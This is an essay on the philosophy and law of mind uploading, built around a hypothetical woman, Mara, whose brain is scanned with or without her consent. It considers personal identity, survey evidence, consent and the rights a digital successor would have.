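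The case for animalism starts with the animal sitting in Mara's chair. It has a working human brain, so presumably it thinks. If Mara is not that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair, and it is unclear how she could know which one she is.

The main difficulty for animalism comes from an imagined transplant. Suppose surgeons move the parts of Mara's brain that hold memory and thought into another woman's head. Most people expect Mara to wake up in the new body, but animalism implies that she stays unconscious in the old one. An animalist can answer that the woman who wakes up has what people care about in Mara without being Mara. This matters for a registrar because a being could then have a good claim to Mara's job or marriage even if animalism is true.

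Other philosophers think that Mara is her brain, or part of it. On this view, a later being is Mara if and only if it has enough of the same brain in working order. This fits the transplant case well, but it implies that the successor in Version A isn't Mara, because the scan cuts her brain into sections. Olson says that a brain is a physical object like a kidney, and that scanning doesn't convert it into information.

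Someone who accepts that people are material can still argue that Mara could survive in the machine. Lynne Rudder Baker and Sydney Shoemaker hold that an organism makes up a person without being that person, as a lump of clay makes up a statue. The statue can outlast the lump if somebody repairs it with new clay, so perhaps a computer could come to make up Mara. Olson replies that this is an assertion that she can survive without her old matter, with no explanation of how.

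He thinks a better defence treats a life as made up of earlier and later parts. On this view, one object consists of Mara's 45 years plus the machine's years, and another consists of the machine's years alone. Both exist, and which of them is a person depends on how people use the word "person".

Olson suggests that we should call a future being Mara only if she has a selfish reason to care what happens to it. To test this, he imagines kidnappers who copy his brain into a computer without harming him, then let him choose whether the human or the computer person is tortured. He would much rather the computer person were tortured, and he concludes that uploading doesn't preserve what matters. But in his example the human original still exists and needs protecting, whereas in Version A Mara has nobody else to prefer. Olson replies that what matters can't depend on whether some other person exists,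 and he knows of no philosopher who treats destructive and harmless scans differently on this point. He admits that he isn't very confident and that his reactions to these cases may be mistaken.

### An unbroken consciousness

Before she signs, Mara may care more about whether she will wake up than about matter or memory. One account makes this the test of identity, so that a later being is Mara if and only if her stream of consciousness continues in it.

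Taken strictly, the requirement of an unbroken stream of consciousness rules out too much, since dreamless sleep and general anaesthesia seem to interrupt it. In *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, an advocate of uploading, gives a more drastic example. To treat some brain aneurysms, surgeons cool the patient to about 10°C and stop the heart for as long as an hour. The neurons stop signalling to one another, but patients wake up afterwards and go on with their lives, and nobody thinks they have become different people.

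Hayworth concludes that a person should identify with the memories and skills stored in the brain's connections, and that the feeling of being one unique self from moment to moment is a useful illusion. The surgery shows that a person can survive a complete stop in communication between neurons, but the patient wakes up with the same brain, so it doesn't show that she can survive losing it.

In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) argues that Mara's question has a definite answer but that nobody knows how to find it. He wants his minimal self to continue, which is the bare first-person perspective that makes an experience his. He can imagine having a different body, character or set of memories and still being himself, so he thinks none of these makes him who he is. The uploaded mind would believe and say that it was Gäb whether or not he had survived.

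Gäb still recommends uploading, because the patient in his example is dying and has nothing to lose. Mara is 45, and if she is healthy she could lose decades of life. His argument also depends heavily on what he can imagine. Somebody who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, but no such water exists. Gäb may be able to imagine himself without his brain or memories only because he doesn't know what he is.

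Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider reach a firmer conclusion. In a passage quoted in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016), they object that a person would have to jump from the brain to the computer without moving there little by little, which would be a very odd way for anything to travel. Olson says Corabi and Schneider also object that uploading would leave a gap in the person's existence, though he can't understand their argument that material things can't have such gaps. Many people would say that a watch exists again when a watchmaker reassembles it a week after taking it apart. But the watchmaker uses the old parts, so this example, like the cold surgery, gives little support to the claim that the successor in Version A is the same person.

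### Whether a slow procedure helps

Many people who think a scan would kill Mara believe that gradual replacement would not. Wiley and Koene argue that the two procedures must get the same verdict. To make the comparison fair, they assume that both produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then imagine a third procedure in between. The devices learn what each neuron does, as in gradual replacement, but they all take over at once when somebody flips a switch.

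The switch and the scan both replace the whole brain in one go, and they differ mainly in where the new brain is. Even the switch moves each neuron's function a little, because the centre of the device is some 10 to 100 microns from the centre of the neuron. Over billions of neurons, this adds up to hundreds of kilometres or more. A critic who thinks distance matters has to say either that identity suddenly fails beyond some limit, or that it fades with distance, so that a brain built across the room is partly Mara and partly somebody new. Wiley and Koene see no good reason to believe either, and it does seem very unlikely that a few metres could decide who somebody is. An animalist could still object, on grounds unrelated to distance, that the switch leaves the rest of Mara's body alive and the scan does not.

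The argument then compares the switch with slow replacement, which takes about 100 days at 10,000 neurons a second and about one day at a million a second. As the rate rises, the procedure becomes more like the switch. A critic who thinks speed matters must again choose between two positions. Either there is a rate above which the result is suddenly no longer Mara, or identity is a matter of degree, so that one artificial brain could be 80% the old Mara and an identical one, made faster, only 30%. Wiley and Koene think it simpler to assume that speed makes no difference, particularly because no test on the finished brain could detect how fast it was made.

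If both comparisons hold, either slow replacement and scanning both preserve identity or neither does. Wiley and Koene favour the view that the person survives both, partly because people already treat two copies of a book as the same book. But someone who is sure that the scan kills Mara could just as well conclude that slow replacement kills her too.

The claim about speed is easier to deny than the claim about distance. Wiley and Koene treat any difference between two physically identical brains as an extra property that nobody could detect. But whether something is the same thing as before depends on its history as well as its present condition. No test on the canvases could tell a painting from a perfect forgery, but only the original was ever in the artist's studio, and a camera there could have recorded that.

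Under Olson's requirement of material continuity, the speed of replacement might matter. During slow replacement, each device joins a brain that still contains earlier parts and works alongside them before the next device arrives. If flipping a switch replaces the whole brain at once, no old brain is left for the devices to join.

The critic still has to say how slow is slow enough. If surgeons replaced half the neurons at once and the other half a year later, it would be hard to say whether that counted as gradual. Wiley and Koene reject a comparison with a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time, where nobody can say exactly when it stops being a heap. Everybody agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, they argue, whereas the dispute here is over whether the two procedures differ at all. That is a fair reply to somebody who prefers gradual replacement only because it feels safer,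 but it is weaker against somebody who already has a reason to require material continuity, because that person can accept a vague boundary. An official who requires material continuity should ask for records of how the replacement was done, since tests on the finished machine can't show whether there was continuity.

### What other people decide

On most of these accounts, identity is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Bamford and Danaher think it is largely a social construct. They argue that society shapes the answers to both Mara's first-person question and everyone else's third-person question, but in different ways.

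Bamford and Danaher think that Mara's sense of who she is depends on other people mostly in the way a wristwatch does. They helped to give her the memories and beliefs that make it up, but it doesn't need their continued support, just as a wristwatch would still be a wristwatch if the society that made it collapsed. Her public identity, like a prime minister's office, would end if people stopped accepting it.

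Bamford and Danaher's main example is the Dalai Lama. The present one was born in 1935 and recognised two years later as the reincarnation of his predecessor. The tradition's tests include whether a child can reliably describe the previous life, pick out the predecessor's possessions and recognise people who were close to him. The predecessor's disciples then take the child in and train him for the role, and he absorbs stories of the earlier life until they become something like memories. Bamford and Danaher use the case to show that a community's belief can pass one identity through many bodies without any technology, not to argue for reincarnation.

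They also point out that other people store part of anyone's identity. When Scott Bolzan forgot his past, the people around him could help him resume his old identity. Benjaman Kyle, who also had amnesia, had nobody to do this and had to build a new one. Mara's spouse and colleagues could help her successor in the same way, or refuse to.

The two authors disagree about how much identity depends on social conditions. Bamford thinks there are only beliefs about who somebody is, with no further fact behind them. Danaher thinks social conditions matter a great deal but that Bamford's view may leave something out. He thinks a hermit who had lived alone since birth would still have some identity, though a much poorer one.

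Bamford and Danaher list five features of a conversion that would make other people more willing to believe in it:

- The procedure transfers a lot of accurate information about the person.
- The machine resembles the original in form and abilities. A successor with only a virtual body would differ in ways that affected its whole social life.
- There is no long gap during which everybody gets used to the person being dead.
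- The body changes part by part, so that nobody has to accept a separate new one.
- Other changes come gradually. Friends who meet after ten years expect to find each other different, but the same differences overnight would alarm them.

Version A does well on preserving information and, if the machine starts soon after the scan, on keeping the gap short. It does badly on bodily continuity. How much the successor looks like Mara may depend on how much she paid.

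This is a plausible prediction, but it could mislead as a guide to a ruling. Suppose Mara planned on a robot with her face, but the money runs out and the successor has to speak from a grey box. Fewer people would believe it was Mara, although its memories and character would be the same.

Recognition can also fail through prejudice. American slave states gave no legal force to marriages between enslaved people. A purely social account correctly describes these couples as legally unmarried, but it doesn't explain why the law wronged them. A community that dislikes machines could deny Mara's successor recognition in much the same way.

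Affection can mislead people too. In the 1550s a man arrived in the French village of Artigat claiming to be Martin Guerre, who had left years earlier. He knew a great deal about Guerre's life, and Guerre's wife and many of the villagers accepted him. He lived as Guerre for about three years, and the real Guerre returned while a court was trying the man as an impostor. People concluded that they had been wrong all along. A widower who talks every evening to a chatbot built from his wife's messages could be just as sincerely mistaken in believing it is her.

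Bamford and Danaher can reply that they never called psychology irrelevant, and that new information often changes what a community believes. Their comparison with a prime minister also suggests a safeguard. A prime minister holds office through a procedure, and a neighbour who dislikes her can't cancel the result. A registrar could decide in advance what counts as evidence. The quality of the scan is evidence that the successor continues Mara's mind, but the successor's face and the number of friends who come to the hearing are not. A long gap may matter for particular rights, such as when the spouse has remarried, but it doesn't make the successor less like Mara.

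The registrar's question can have a reasonable answer even though no ruling can settle whether Mara will wake up. In Version A, there is a reasonable case for presuming that the successor should count as Mara, because its memories and plans come from hers, nobody else claims to be her, and the bank keeps its debtor. The presumption disadvantages her heirs, who would inherit if the law counted her as dead. It no longer holds if there is good evidence that the successor doesn't feel anything or that the scan was poor.

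### What people believe

If recognition depends partly on belief, current beliefs matter. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers whether a person survives when a digital emulation replaces the brain. Nearly 1,800 philosophers took the survey, though not all of them answered every question. Of those who answered this one, a little over half chose or leaned towards death, and a little over a quarter chose or leaned towards survival.

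Opinion was more evenly divided on the teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds a copy elsewhere. According to McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, 40.1% said this would be death, 35.2% said survival, and 7.5% said there was no fact of the matter. The difference from the uploading results may come partly from doubts about whether a digital emulation would be conscious, so the answers on uploading don't cleanly measure views about identity.

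McKenzie and colleagues put a similar question to people who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. They invited 46 people between April and June 2025, and 22 replied. Of these, 59% mostly or fully expected that an emulation done as well as possible would be revival with continuity of experience, and another 14% leaned that way. One person was unsure, and 23% leaned against the idea or mostly or fully rejected it.

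The sample is tiny, so each person counts for almost five percentage points. It is also far from neutral, because McKenzie and colleagues recruited through a biostasis conference and professional networks, and they acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be optimistic, partly for financial reasons. Even so, almost a quarter of the group leaned against emulation as revival. Expertise in preserving tissue doesn't settle whether an emulation is the same person, since people can agree on everything about a scan and still disagree about whether Mara survives it.

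Two papers from Finland examine whether people approve of uploading. For *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues ran four studies with 952 participants: 268 Americans online, two groups of visitors to a library in Espoo (160 and 221 people), and 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations. Participants read a story in which tiny machines replace a scientist's neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

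In all four studies, people who cared more about moral purity condemned the scientist more, and people who knew and liked science fiction approved of him more. In the two studies that measured sexual disgust, people who were more prone to it were more likely to condemn him. These differences were modest. Among the students, purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction together explained about 9% of the variation in approval.

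Laakasuo and colleagues also varied details of the story. It made no significant difference whether the mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, but with only about 40 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small effect. In another study, it made no significant difference whether the scientist's heart stopped along with his brain.

People who were more anxious about death approved of uploading more, though the link faded once the analysis included disgust. The paper also reports more approval among people who condemn suicide, and presents this as evidence that people don't see uploading as suicide. But it says that higher scores on the suicide scale mean greater tolerance of suicide, so approval may actually have been higher among people who tolerate it, and the result is weak evidence.

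The later paper, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), used a similar story with 1,007 participants from Prolific. The researchers had the body die so that participants would not imagine two copies of the same mind, which makes the story quite close to Version A. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among people who believed in no afterlife, 4.21 among those who were uncertain and 3.91 among believers.

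People who felt more strongly that their own life mattered also approved less, but the correlation was weak, at −0.19. These analyses were exploratory and would need to be repeated before anyone relied on the details. The Prolific sample may not represent the general public.

Neither paper examined whether participants thought the person in the computer was still the scientist. The story more or less settles this, because he wakes up there. A participant could believe he survived and still find what he did disgusting, or approve of his choice while thinking it killed him. John Protzko's brain-swap experiments, which test whether people think obligations follow the mind or the body, are closer to the problem a registrar would face.

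The figures give some idea of how people might treat a successor. If disgust and religious belief affect approval of uploading, they may also affect how a jury or an employer treats Mara's successor, which is a reason to set the standards of evidence before the hearing. The figures can't show whether Mara survived, just as a vote couldn't have made the impostor in Artigat Martin Guerre.

Opinion would probably change once successors existed. Hayworth expects people to stop asking whether an upload is the same person after surgeons have done the procedure a few times. That might happen, but one of the biostasis practitioners noted that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic. A hundred successors who had all expected to survive would therefore add very little evidence that any of them had survived.

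## Conversion with consent and without it

In Version A Mara asks for the scan, and in Version B somebody forces it on her. Suppose the equipment is the same, both scans are equally good and her body dies either way. Both successors remember the mortgage and the child's bedtime, and an expert could tell the two machines apart only by their memories of the last day.

Mara's consent to the conversion doesn't affect whether the successor is Mara. Whether identity depends on memory, the organism, the brain or unbroken consciousness, the answer is the same with her consent or without it. So if rights follow the person, a successor created without her consent has as good a claim to her house as one created with it.

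In ordinary medicine, a patient's social rights and obligations do not depend on whether she consented to an operation. A surgeon who removes a kidney without asking commits a serious wrong, but the patient is still married, still owes her debts and still owns her car. Nobody would make her prove that she had agreed to the operation before letting her drive.

The argument leaves open whether either successor is Mara. An abductor's scan may be worse in practice, because he is in a hurry or has poor equipment. That would weaken the claim in Version B, but a careless clinic's scan would weaken the claim in Version A just as much.

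The social account is harder to fit in. If Mara's public identity depends on what others accept, as Bamford and Danaher think, a volunteer has an advantage over an abductor's victim, because she can tell her friends beforehand and ask them to treat the machine as her. The victim's friends may spend a year believing she is dead. This is a fair prediction of how people would react, but using it to decide claims would penalise Mara for the abductor's secrecy.

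### What consent does change

An operation that would otherwise be an assault is usually lawful if the patient consents, but in most legal systems consent is no defence to killing. If the law counts the destruction of Mara's brain as her death, the technician in Version A may have committed a crime despite her signed consent, and the one in Version B certainly has. In both versions, any crime is the technician's and gives no reason to take rights away from the successor.

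Consent also gives Mara time to arrange what she passes on. Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, points out that if the law treats the machine as the same person, there may be no inheritance proceedings, because the fortune and the debts stay with the same person. A careful Mara would still write a will in the successor's favour, in case a court later decides that she died in the scanner. If the successor has standing to inherit, the will would get it the house, but not the marriage or the vote, which she could not bequeath. The successor in Version B has an equally good claim to be Mara, but no such will to rely on if that claim fails.

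Compensation is simple in Version A, where the successor can complain only if the company delivered less than it promised. In Version B the abductor clearly owes somebody compensation, but who that is depends on whether the successor is Mara. If it is, she can sue for the loss of her body. If Mara is dead, her family can sue for her death, but the successor would have trouble suing on its own behalf. It would never have existed without the abduction, so it can't easily argue that the abduction left it worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. A court could avoid the problem by ordering the abductor to pay for the successor's upkeep, just as parents owe child support without anyone having to show that the child would have been better off not existing.

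It is less clear whether Mara's own view of what counts as her should help determine the answer. Nozick thought that people weigh closeness for themselves. Fight Aging!'s *A Copy of the Self* (2016) describes the cryonics community as split between people who would be satisfied with an emulation and people who want their original tissue repaired. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of cryonicists felt that an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter.

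Hayworth tells a story that counts against letting such views decide. A patient who needs brain-cooling surgery refuses it because his theory of identity says he wouldn't survive the interruption, and he dies of his illness, "killed by bad philosophy". If the surgeons had operated, he would have woken up whatever he believed. The story suggests that a person's opinion about survival can be wrong, though it can't show that a scan preserves anybody.

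The same point applies after the conversion, because a faithful emulation keeps the original's doubts. If Mara was an animalist and somebody converted her by force, her successor may tell the registrar that it isn't Mara. Mara would have said the same, so the denial is evidence that the copy is faithful. People with Cotard's syndrome sometimes insist that they are dead, but they still keep their property. If the successor sincerely doesn't want the house, it can give it to the child without the registrar first deciding whether the successor is Mara.

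### Agreeing when nobody knows who will wake up

Conversion makes nearly all the conditions for valid medical consent harder to meet. The patient must normally be an adult who can understand the decision, is free from pressure, knows the main risks and alternatives, and can change her mind.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, ask who should be uploaded first, assuming that the volunteer stays alive alongside the emulation. They want only volunteers aged at least 21, and a long training period in which people can think about the consequences and drop out. They would exclude project staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. They compare the first volunteer to donors to the Human Genome Project, who could not withdraw their DNA sequence once it was in a public database. Withdrawal is harder with an emulation, because ethical rules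 may forbid switching it off just because the volunteer regrets it. They also admit that nobody could give the volunteer a complete list of the risks.

A provider could still tell Mara a good deal. Linssen and Koene's *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* describes a trade-off between how well a model performs and what it costs to collect the data and run the model. Mara should therefore know what the cheaper package leaves out. She should also know who controls the operating system, which McKenzie and colleagues list as a safety concern, who pays if her money runs out, and how fast the company plans to run her. The philosopher Nicholas Agar points out that the brain's fastest processes, such as those that keep people from falling over, tend to be unconscious, and he wonders whether a mind that ran a million times faster could be conscious at all.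 This is speculation, but a provider could easily mention it in a leaflet.

An honest provider can tell Mara only that philosophers disagree about the biggest question, whether she will survive. A drug company testing a new medicine can promise that the trial will produce an answer, but the provider has to tell her that even her own conversion won't produce one, because the successor would say it had survived whether or not she had.

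Agar argues that this uncertainty is enough reason to refuse. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), he models his argument on Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God as the best bet for somebody who is unsure. Agar's bet is on whether computers can be conscious, as Kurzweil thinks and Searle denies. If Mara refuses the conversion, she lives whoever is right, and may benefit from whatever medicine can do for a biological brain. If she converts and Kurzweil is right, she lives longer, free of disease and with a much better mind. If she converts and Searle is right, she is dead, and a machine that experiences nothing has taken her place. Agar thinks that even somebody who is 80% sure of Kurzweil's view should refuse.

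Whether 20% doubt is enough depends on what Mara gives up and what she might gain. Let *p* be the probability that she survives, *B* the value of the life she would have had without converting, and *U* the value of her life as a machine if she survives. If death counts as zero, converting is worthwhile when *p* × *U* is greater than *B*. At 80%, life as a machine has to be worth more than 1.25 times the life she gives up. If she expects another 40 good years, she needs more than 50 equally good years as a machine. Someone with six months to live needs more than seven and a half equally good months.

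Believers in uploading would say that it offers thousands of years of life. Agar replies that people don't value huge prizes in proportion to their size. Most would rather have a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, though both are worth 100,000 dollars on average. He adds that a vastly enhanced mind might lose its current concerns, and that most parents would find it chilling to learn that they would soon stop caring about their children's welfare. Mara, who has a 12-year-old child, might give that risk more weight than the extra centuries. But this is an argument against radical enhancement, and she could ask for a machine that leaves her mind as it is.

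Agar says that his alternatives are binary, since one either survives or doesn't. But his table of outcomes leaves out the possibility that the machine is conscious and is somebody else. If Mara thinks there is an 80% chance that the machine would be conscious, and a 60% chance that it would be her if it were, her chance of surviving is only 48%. She would then need more than 83 good years as a machine to make up for the 40 she gives up. Including this possibility strengthens Agar's case for refusing. The possibility also matters to an official, because the machine would then be a new person who needs protection.

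Neil Levy replies in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that people can't live by a rule against doing anything that might mean death, because too many actions would break it. According to Danaher's account on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Levy's examples include crossing the road and getting the partial brain implants that Agar himself accepts, which might end consciousness if the brain is less modular than people think. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes.

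Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters. According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), he now relies on epistemic modesty, the principle that you should take seriously the chance that you're wrong when equally informed people disagree with you. He imagines an offer of a small sum if your philosophical views are true and death if they are false. He is fairly sure of physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but he wouldn't take the bet. Danaher objects that this only restates the wager in more general terms. The bet also assumes a small prize, whereas somebody dying of cancer has a great deal to gain from conversion and little to lose. Agar agrees that conversion might be rational for such a person. He expects such cases to be rare because he thinks medicine will learn to extend biological life indefinitely before anybody learns to upload. If uploading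 comes first, most candidates may be people for whom his argument has little force.

Agar's wager concerns whether Mara would be wise to sign. A competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, and hospital staff usually respect the refusal, however unwise they think it is. An official who agrees with Agar should make sure that Mara has heard his argument, but shouldn't treat her signature as void because she rejected it.

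Some procedures might allow better consent than others. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* discusses a proposal by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe. Surgeons would separate the two halves of the brain and connect each to an artificial half, in the hope that consciousness would spread across both. They would later join the artificial halves into a complete digital mind. Partway through, a patient could in principle describe the experience and ask to stop, which is impossible during a destructive scan. However, a positive report wouldn't prove that the artificial half felt anything.

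The Oxford Uehiro Centre doubts that "did the patient survive?" has a clear answer after such a procedure, and suggests asking whether what matters to the patient persists. That would be a good question for a consent form. Mara may want her child to have a parent who remembers the bedtime stories, and conversion might provide that even if she dies. But if she wants to see the child grow up herself, she has to survive the conversion.

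### A destructive scan compared with assisted dying

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg says that making a human emulation by destroying the brain is like assisted suicide with an unknown chance of "success". The Center for Bioethics and Culture, a campaign group, calls it euthanasia followed by a digital clone in *Transhumanist Culture Wars* (2023). By contrast, *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* draws on Parfit to argue that a person may survive the loss of their organic body.

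Unlike Mara, who wants to go on living, somebody who asks for assisted dying wants to die, usually to escape suffering, and the doctor's success is certain and visible. Because Mara wants to live, the technician could appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harmful side effects that the agent foresees but doesn't intend. This defence is limited, because the doctrine doesn't allow harm as a means to the good result, and slicing the brain is how the technician gets the scan. A defender could answer that the means is only the slicing, and that death is a further effect which everyone hopes to avoid. But it is hard to separate cutting up somebody's whole brain from killing her, unless the scan really does save her.

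An official who can't tell whether a conversion is a killing could set conditions for it as if it were. Oregon's assisted dying law, for instance, covers only adults whom doctors expect to die within six months. Under a similar rule, Mara, who is healthy at 45, couldn't have Version A. Brain preservation today starts even later. McKenzie and colleagues explain that teams begin only after legal death, ideally within about ten minutes of the heart stopping. Quality would be highest if they began before death, as people sometimes do with pets. A rule that delays the scan in case it kills people therefore also makes it worse for anyone who might survive it.

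Limiting conversion to the dying would exclude those who have most to lose, which fits Agar's argument. But everyone who signs would then be frightened, ill and short of time. In assisted dying, people usually worry about pressure from relatives who stand to inherit. If a successor keeps the estate, relatives inherit nothing and the company may collect fees for centuries, so the pressure is more likely to come from the company.

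### Signing away your rights

The law scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin examine this kind of pressure through the comedy series *Upload* in JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021). The piece is the short version of an article later published as *The Law Of The Upload* (2024). The main character, Nathan, accepts the terms of service of a company, Horizen, while he is dying on a hospital trolley. Under those terms he loses his legal personhood, his property and any right to go to court. As an upload he can't work or make contracts, and Horizen owns everything he creates. His girlfriend holds the account, so she decides what he wears and eats and could have him deleted.

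Marinotti and Lubin think that Californian courts would uphold such terms. Unequal bargaining power alone isn't enough to defeat a take-it-or-leave-it contract there; the result must also be overly harsh or one-sided. They argue that courts in the world of the series don't see uploads as persons and so wouldn't see their mistreatment as harsh. The activists in the series make things worse by campaigning for everyone's right to be uploaded instead of for the rights of people who already are.

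Their warning about vulnerable customers is convincing, but their reading of the law seems too pessimistic. Under California's Civil Code, courts consider whether a term was unconscionable when the parties made the contract. Nathan was a living man then, and a court could easily find it harsh that he gave up everything he owned and every legal protection he had.

The company also faces a dilemma if Mara signs terms under which her successor has no rights, works without pay and may be edited at any time. If the successor is Mara, she keeps all the protections she had when she signed, and most legal systems don't let people sell themselves into slavery. If the successor is somebody else, it never signed anything, and Mara can't sign away another person's freedom any more than she could sign her child into unpaid service.

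The company could defend itself by saying that the successor is nobody. But it sold Mara a life after her body's death, so this defence would mean admitting that it never delivered one, and her family could then ask for the money back. A refund wouldn't help a successor that does feel. Neither the company's claim nor a customer's earlier agreement can settle whether a being has standing, because that depends on what the being is like.

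A statute is harder to overcome than a contract. If a statute says that no machine can be a person, a court may have to apply it whoever the successor is, and Nathan would be in the same position even if the terms of service were void. A successor's rights may therefore depend on which state its server is in.

The successor can't use the dilemma to get free hosting either. If it claims to be Mara, it has to accept her ordinary obligations, including paying a fair price for the electricity. If it is a new person, a court might still make it pay a reasonable amount for what it needs to stay alive, as courts sometimes do with minors. At 1,000 a month, the 240,000 that Mara has in her house would pay for 20 years. After that the successor would need a job, so a term that stopped it from working would probably lead to its death.

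### Four ways to convert someone without consent

Mara might agree to have her brain preserved and scanned, with instructions to keep the file until her child is grown up, and a thief might copy the file and run it the following week. She consented to the scan but not to being run, or at least not by the thief. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) consider how far computer security affects the dangers of emulation. They tentatively favour open research, but warn that openness could be more dangerous if computers turn out to be impossible to secure. If Mara's file leaked, strangers could run her for as long as copies of it exist.

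The natural remedy for theft is to return the stolen goods. Here that would mean handing a running successor to whoever owns the file, or deleting it along with the thief's other copies, and both would be terrible mistakes if it can feel. *Orphan consciousness* (2022) reports a harder version that Paul Bernal raised at a conference, in which an upload exists but nobody knows any longer where it came from. If its memories are good, it may be able to say who it is, and investigators can check. If they aren't, it can still have rights of its own, but there is no estate for it to claim. (Where the thief's victim is still alive, there are two claimants.)

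Emergency conversion needn't involve a wrongdoer. Suppose Mara arrives at hospital unconscious and dying, and a doctor converts her because nothing else can be done. Doctors may normally give an unconscious patient urgent treatment if she hasn't refused it in advance, largely because nearly everybody would want it. That reasoning is weak here, since even cryonicists are split about evenly over whether an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

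The doctor also has more time than in most emergencies. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners how long it would remain possible to trace at least 95% of the synapses in a brain if cooling began within minutes of the heart stopping. Most thought the odds would fall to even somewhere between a few hours and a few days, with the biggest cluster of estimates around 12 to 24 hours. These are guesses by a small and optimistic group, and preserving the brain may become much harder well before then. Still, a doctor could often preserve the brain first and delay the conversion until somebody has found out what Mara wanted. If the doctor has already converted her in good faith, the successor has the same claim as in Version A, though the successor may have nobody to sue.

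A state might order conversions to save money on prisons, or to keep the skills of a dying weapons engineer. The conversion would be lawful under the state's own rules, and the state would employ the registrar who hears the claim and may own the computer that the successor runs on. The law has treated living people as dead before. Under English common law, a man who became a monk or was banished by a court could suffer "civil death", and his heirs could take his land. A government that converts its opponents, declares them dead and confiscates their houses would be doing something similar. Foreign courts and later governments therefore have good reason not to treat the official death certificate as final. The lawfulness of the order doesn't affect who the successor is, just as Mara's signature didn't.

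Converting someone who refused in advance looks like the worst case. Fight Aging! argues that preserved people can protect themselves from being scanned only by leaving a request that lasts, and suggests, perhaps jokingly, a metal plate under the tongue. Suppose Mara had such a plate and somebody ignored it. Her family may say that the only way to respect her wishes now is to switch the machine off.

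This doesn't follow. If the successor is Mara, she is a competent adult whose present wishes replace her earlier ones, as they would for any patient who woke up after an operation she had refused and was glad to be alive. If the successor is somebody else, Mara's plate doesn't give anybody the right to kill that person. Either way, her refusal doesn't justify deleting the successor unless the successor wants to stop. In that case it should be allowed to, after enough time and help to be sure.

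The refusal matters more for property. Mara may have written a will that leaves everything to her child and nothing to any machine. The will applies if she died in the scanner, but if she survived, she is free to change it. An official who is close to undecided about her survival would still have her clear statement of who should get the house, and it seems reasonable to let that count in the child's favour. Advance refusal is therefore the weakest of the four cases for carrying over property, though it doesn't affect the successor's right to go on existing.

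### Whether the victim is dead

The best-known principle in the successor's favor is that people shouldn't lose their rights because somebody has wronged them. The abductor has already taken Mara's body. If the law then takes her house, marriage and post because she now runs on a computer, it adds to the harm he did her.

The reply is that Mara is dead and the machine is a new being with her memories. *Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that even if an emulation of somebody's brain is conscious, that doesn't necessarily mean we should identify it with that person. On this view the principle protects Mara's family, because the abductor has killed the child's mother and carry-over would give the child's inheritance to the machine that the crime produced.

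The principle seems unable to settle this, because both sides accept it and disagree only about who the victim is. Any reason an official has to presume that the successor counts as Mara in Version A also applies in Version B. The families' positions differ, though, because Mara chose to put their inheritance at risk in Version A, while nobody entitled to make that choice did so in Version B. Until a hearing, it would be sensible to let the successor use the money it needs to keep running and to stop anyone from selling the house.

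Both sides should also agree that the new machine needs care. Sandberg told Live Science that even if we doubt that emulated people have feelings or deserve rights, it is better to assume they do. He expects that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, which people would have a duty to care for and perhaps no right to switch off. He is unsure whether scientists could put such an emulation in storage and try to make a better one. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, and suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain out of the model. Painkillers are the safer choice for Mara's successor, because leaving out pain would remove part of her.

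Some successors may be too damaged to say what they want. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg worries about emulations that have rights but whose existence isn't worth experiencing, and asks when somebody should shut them down. In Version A, Mara can leave instructions for this, which would be useful evidence if her successor can't speak. In Version B, she leaves no instructions, so the official would need to find the successor a guardian, and it shouldn't be somebody who inherits if the successor stops.

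Consent to the scan doesn't cover what is later done to the machine made from it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the scans of thousands of eager volunteers. The company erases her memories, deceives her about whether she is in the real world, and returns her to earlier states in which she works better. The volunteers agreed to give their scans, but nobody asked Emma whether she agreed to this treatment. An abductor could do the same to Mara's successor every evening, so that it never learned how long it had been captive. The duty of care therefore has to include a record of every reset and edit, kept by someone other than the machine's maker.

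### What each rule rewards

Potential abductors can also learn from a rule about successors what they could gain. In Mara's case, that could include the 240,000 in her house and her skills as a teacher.

| Rule for the successor | What an abductor could gain | What others could gain |
|---|---|---|
| No standing | A worker he owns, who knows Mara's passwords and can't sue him | Her heirs get the 240,000 |
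| Fresh grant | Her knowledge, until somebody finds the machine | Her heirs get the 240,000, and people who convert willingly can leave debts behind |
| Carry-over, with the abductor still running the machine | Influence over her vote, the 240,000 and her pension | Her bank keeps its debtor |
| Carry-over, with somebody independent running it | Very little | Her bank keeps its debtor, and her heirs wait, perhaps forever |

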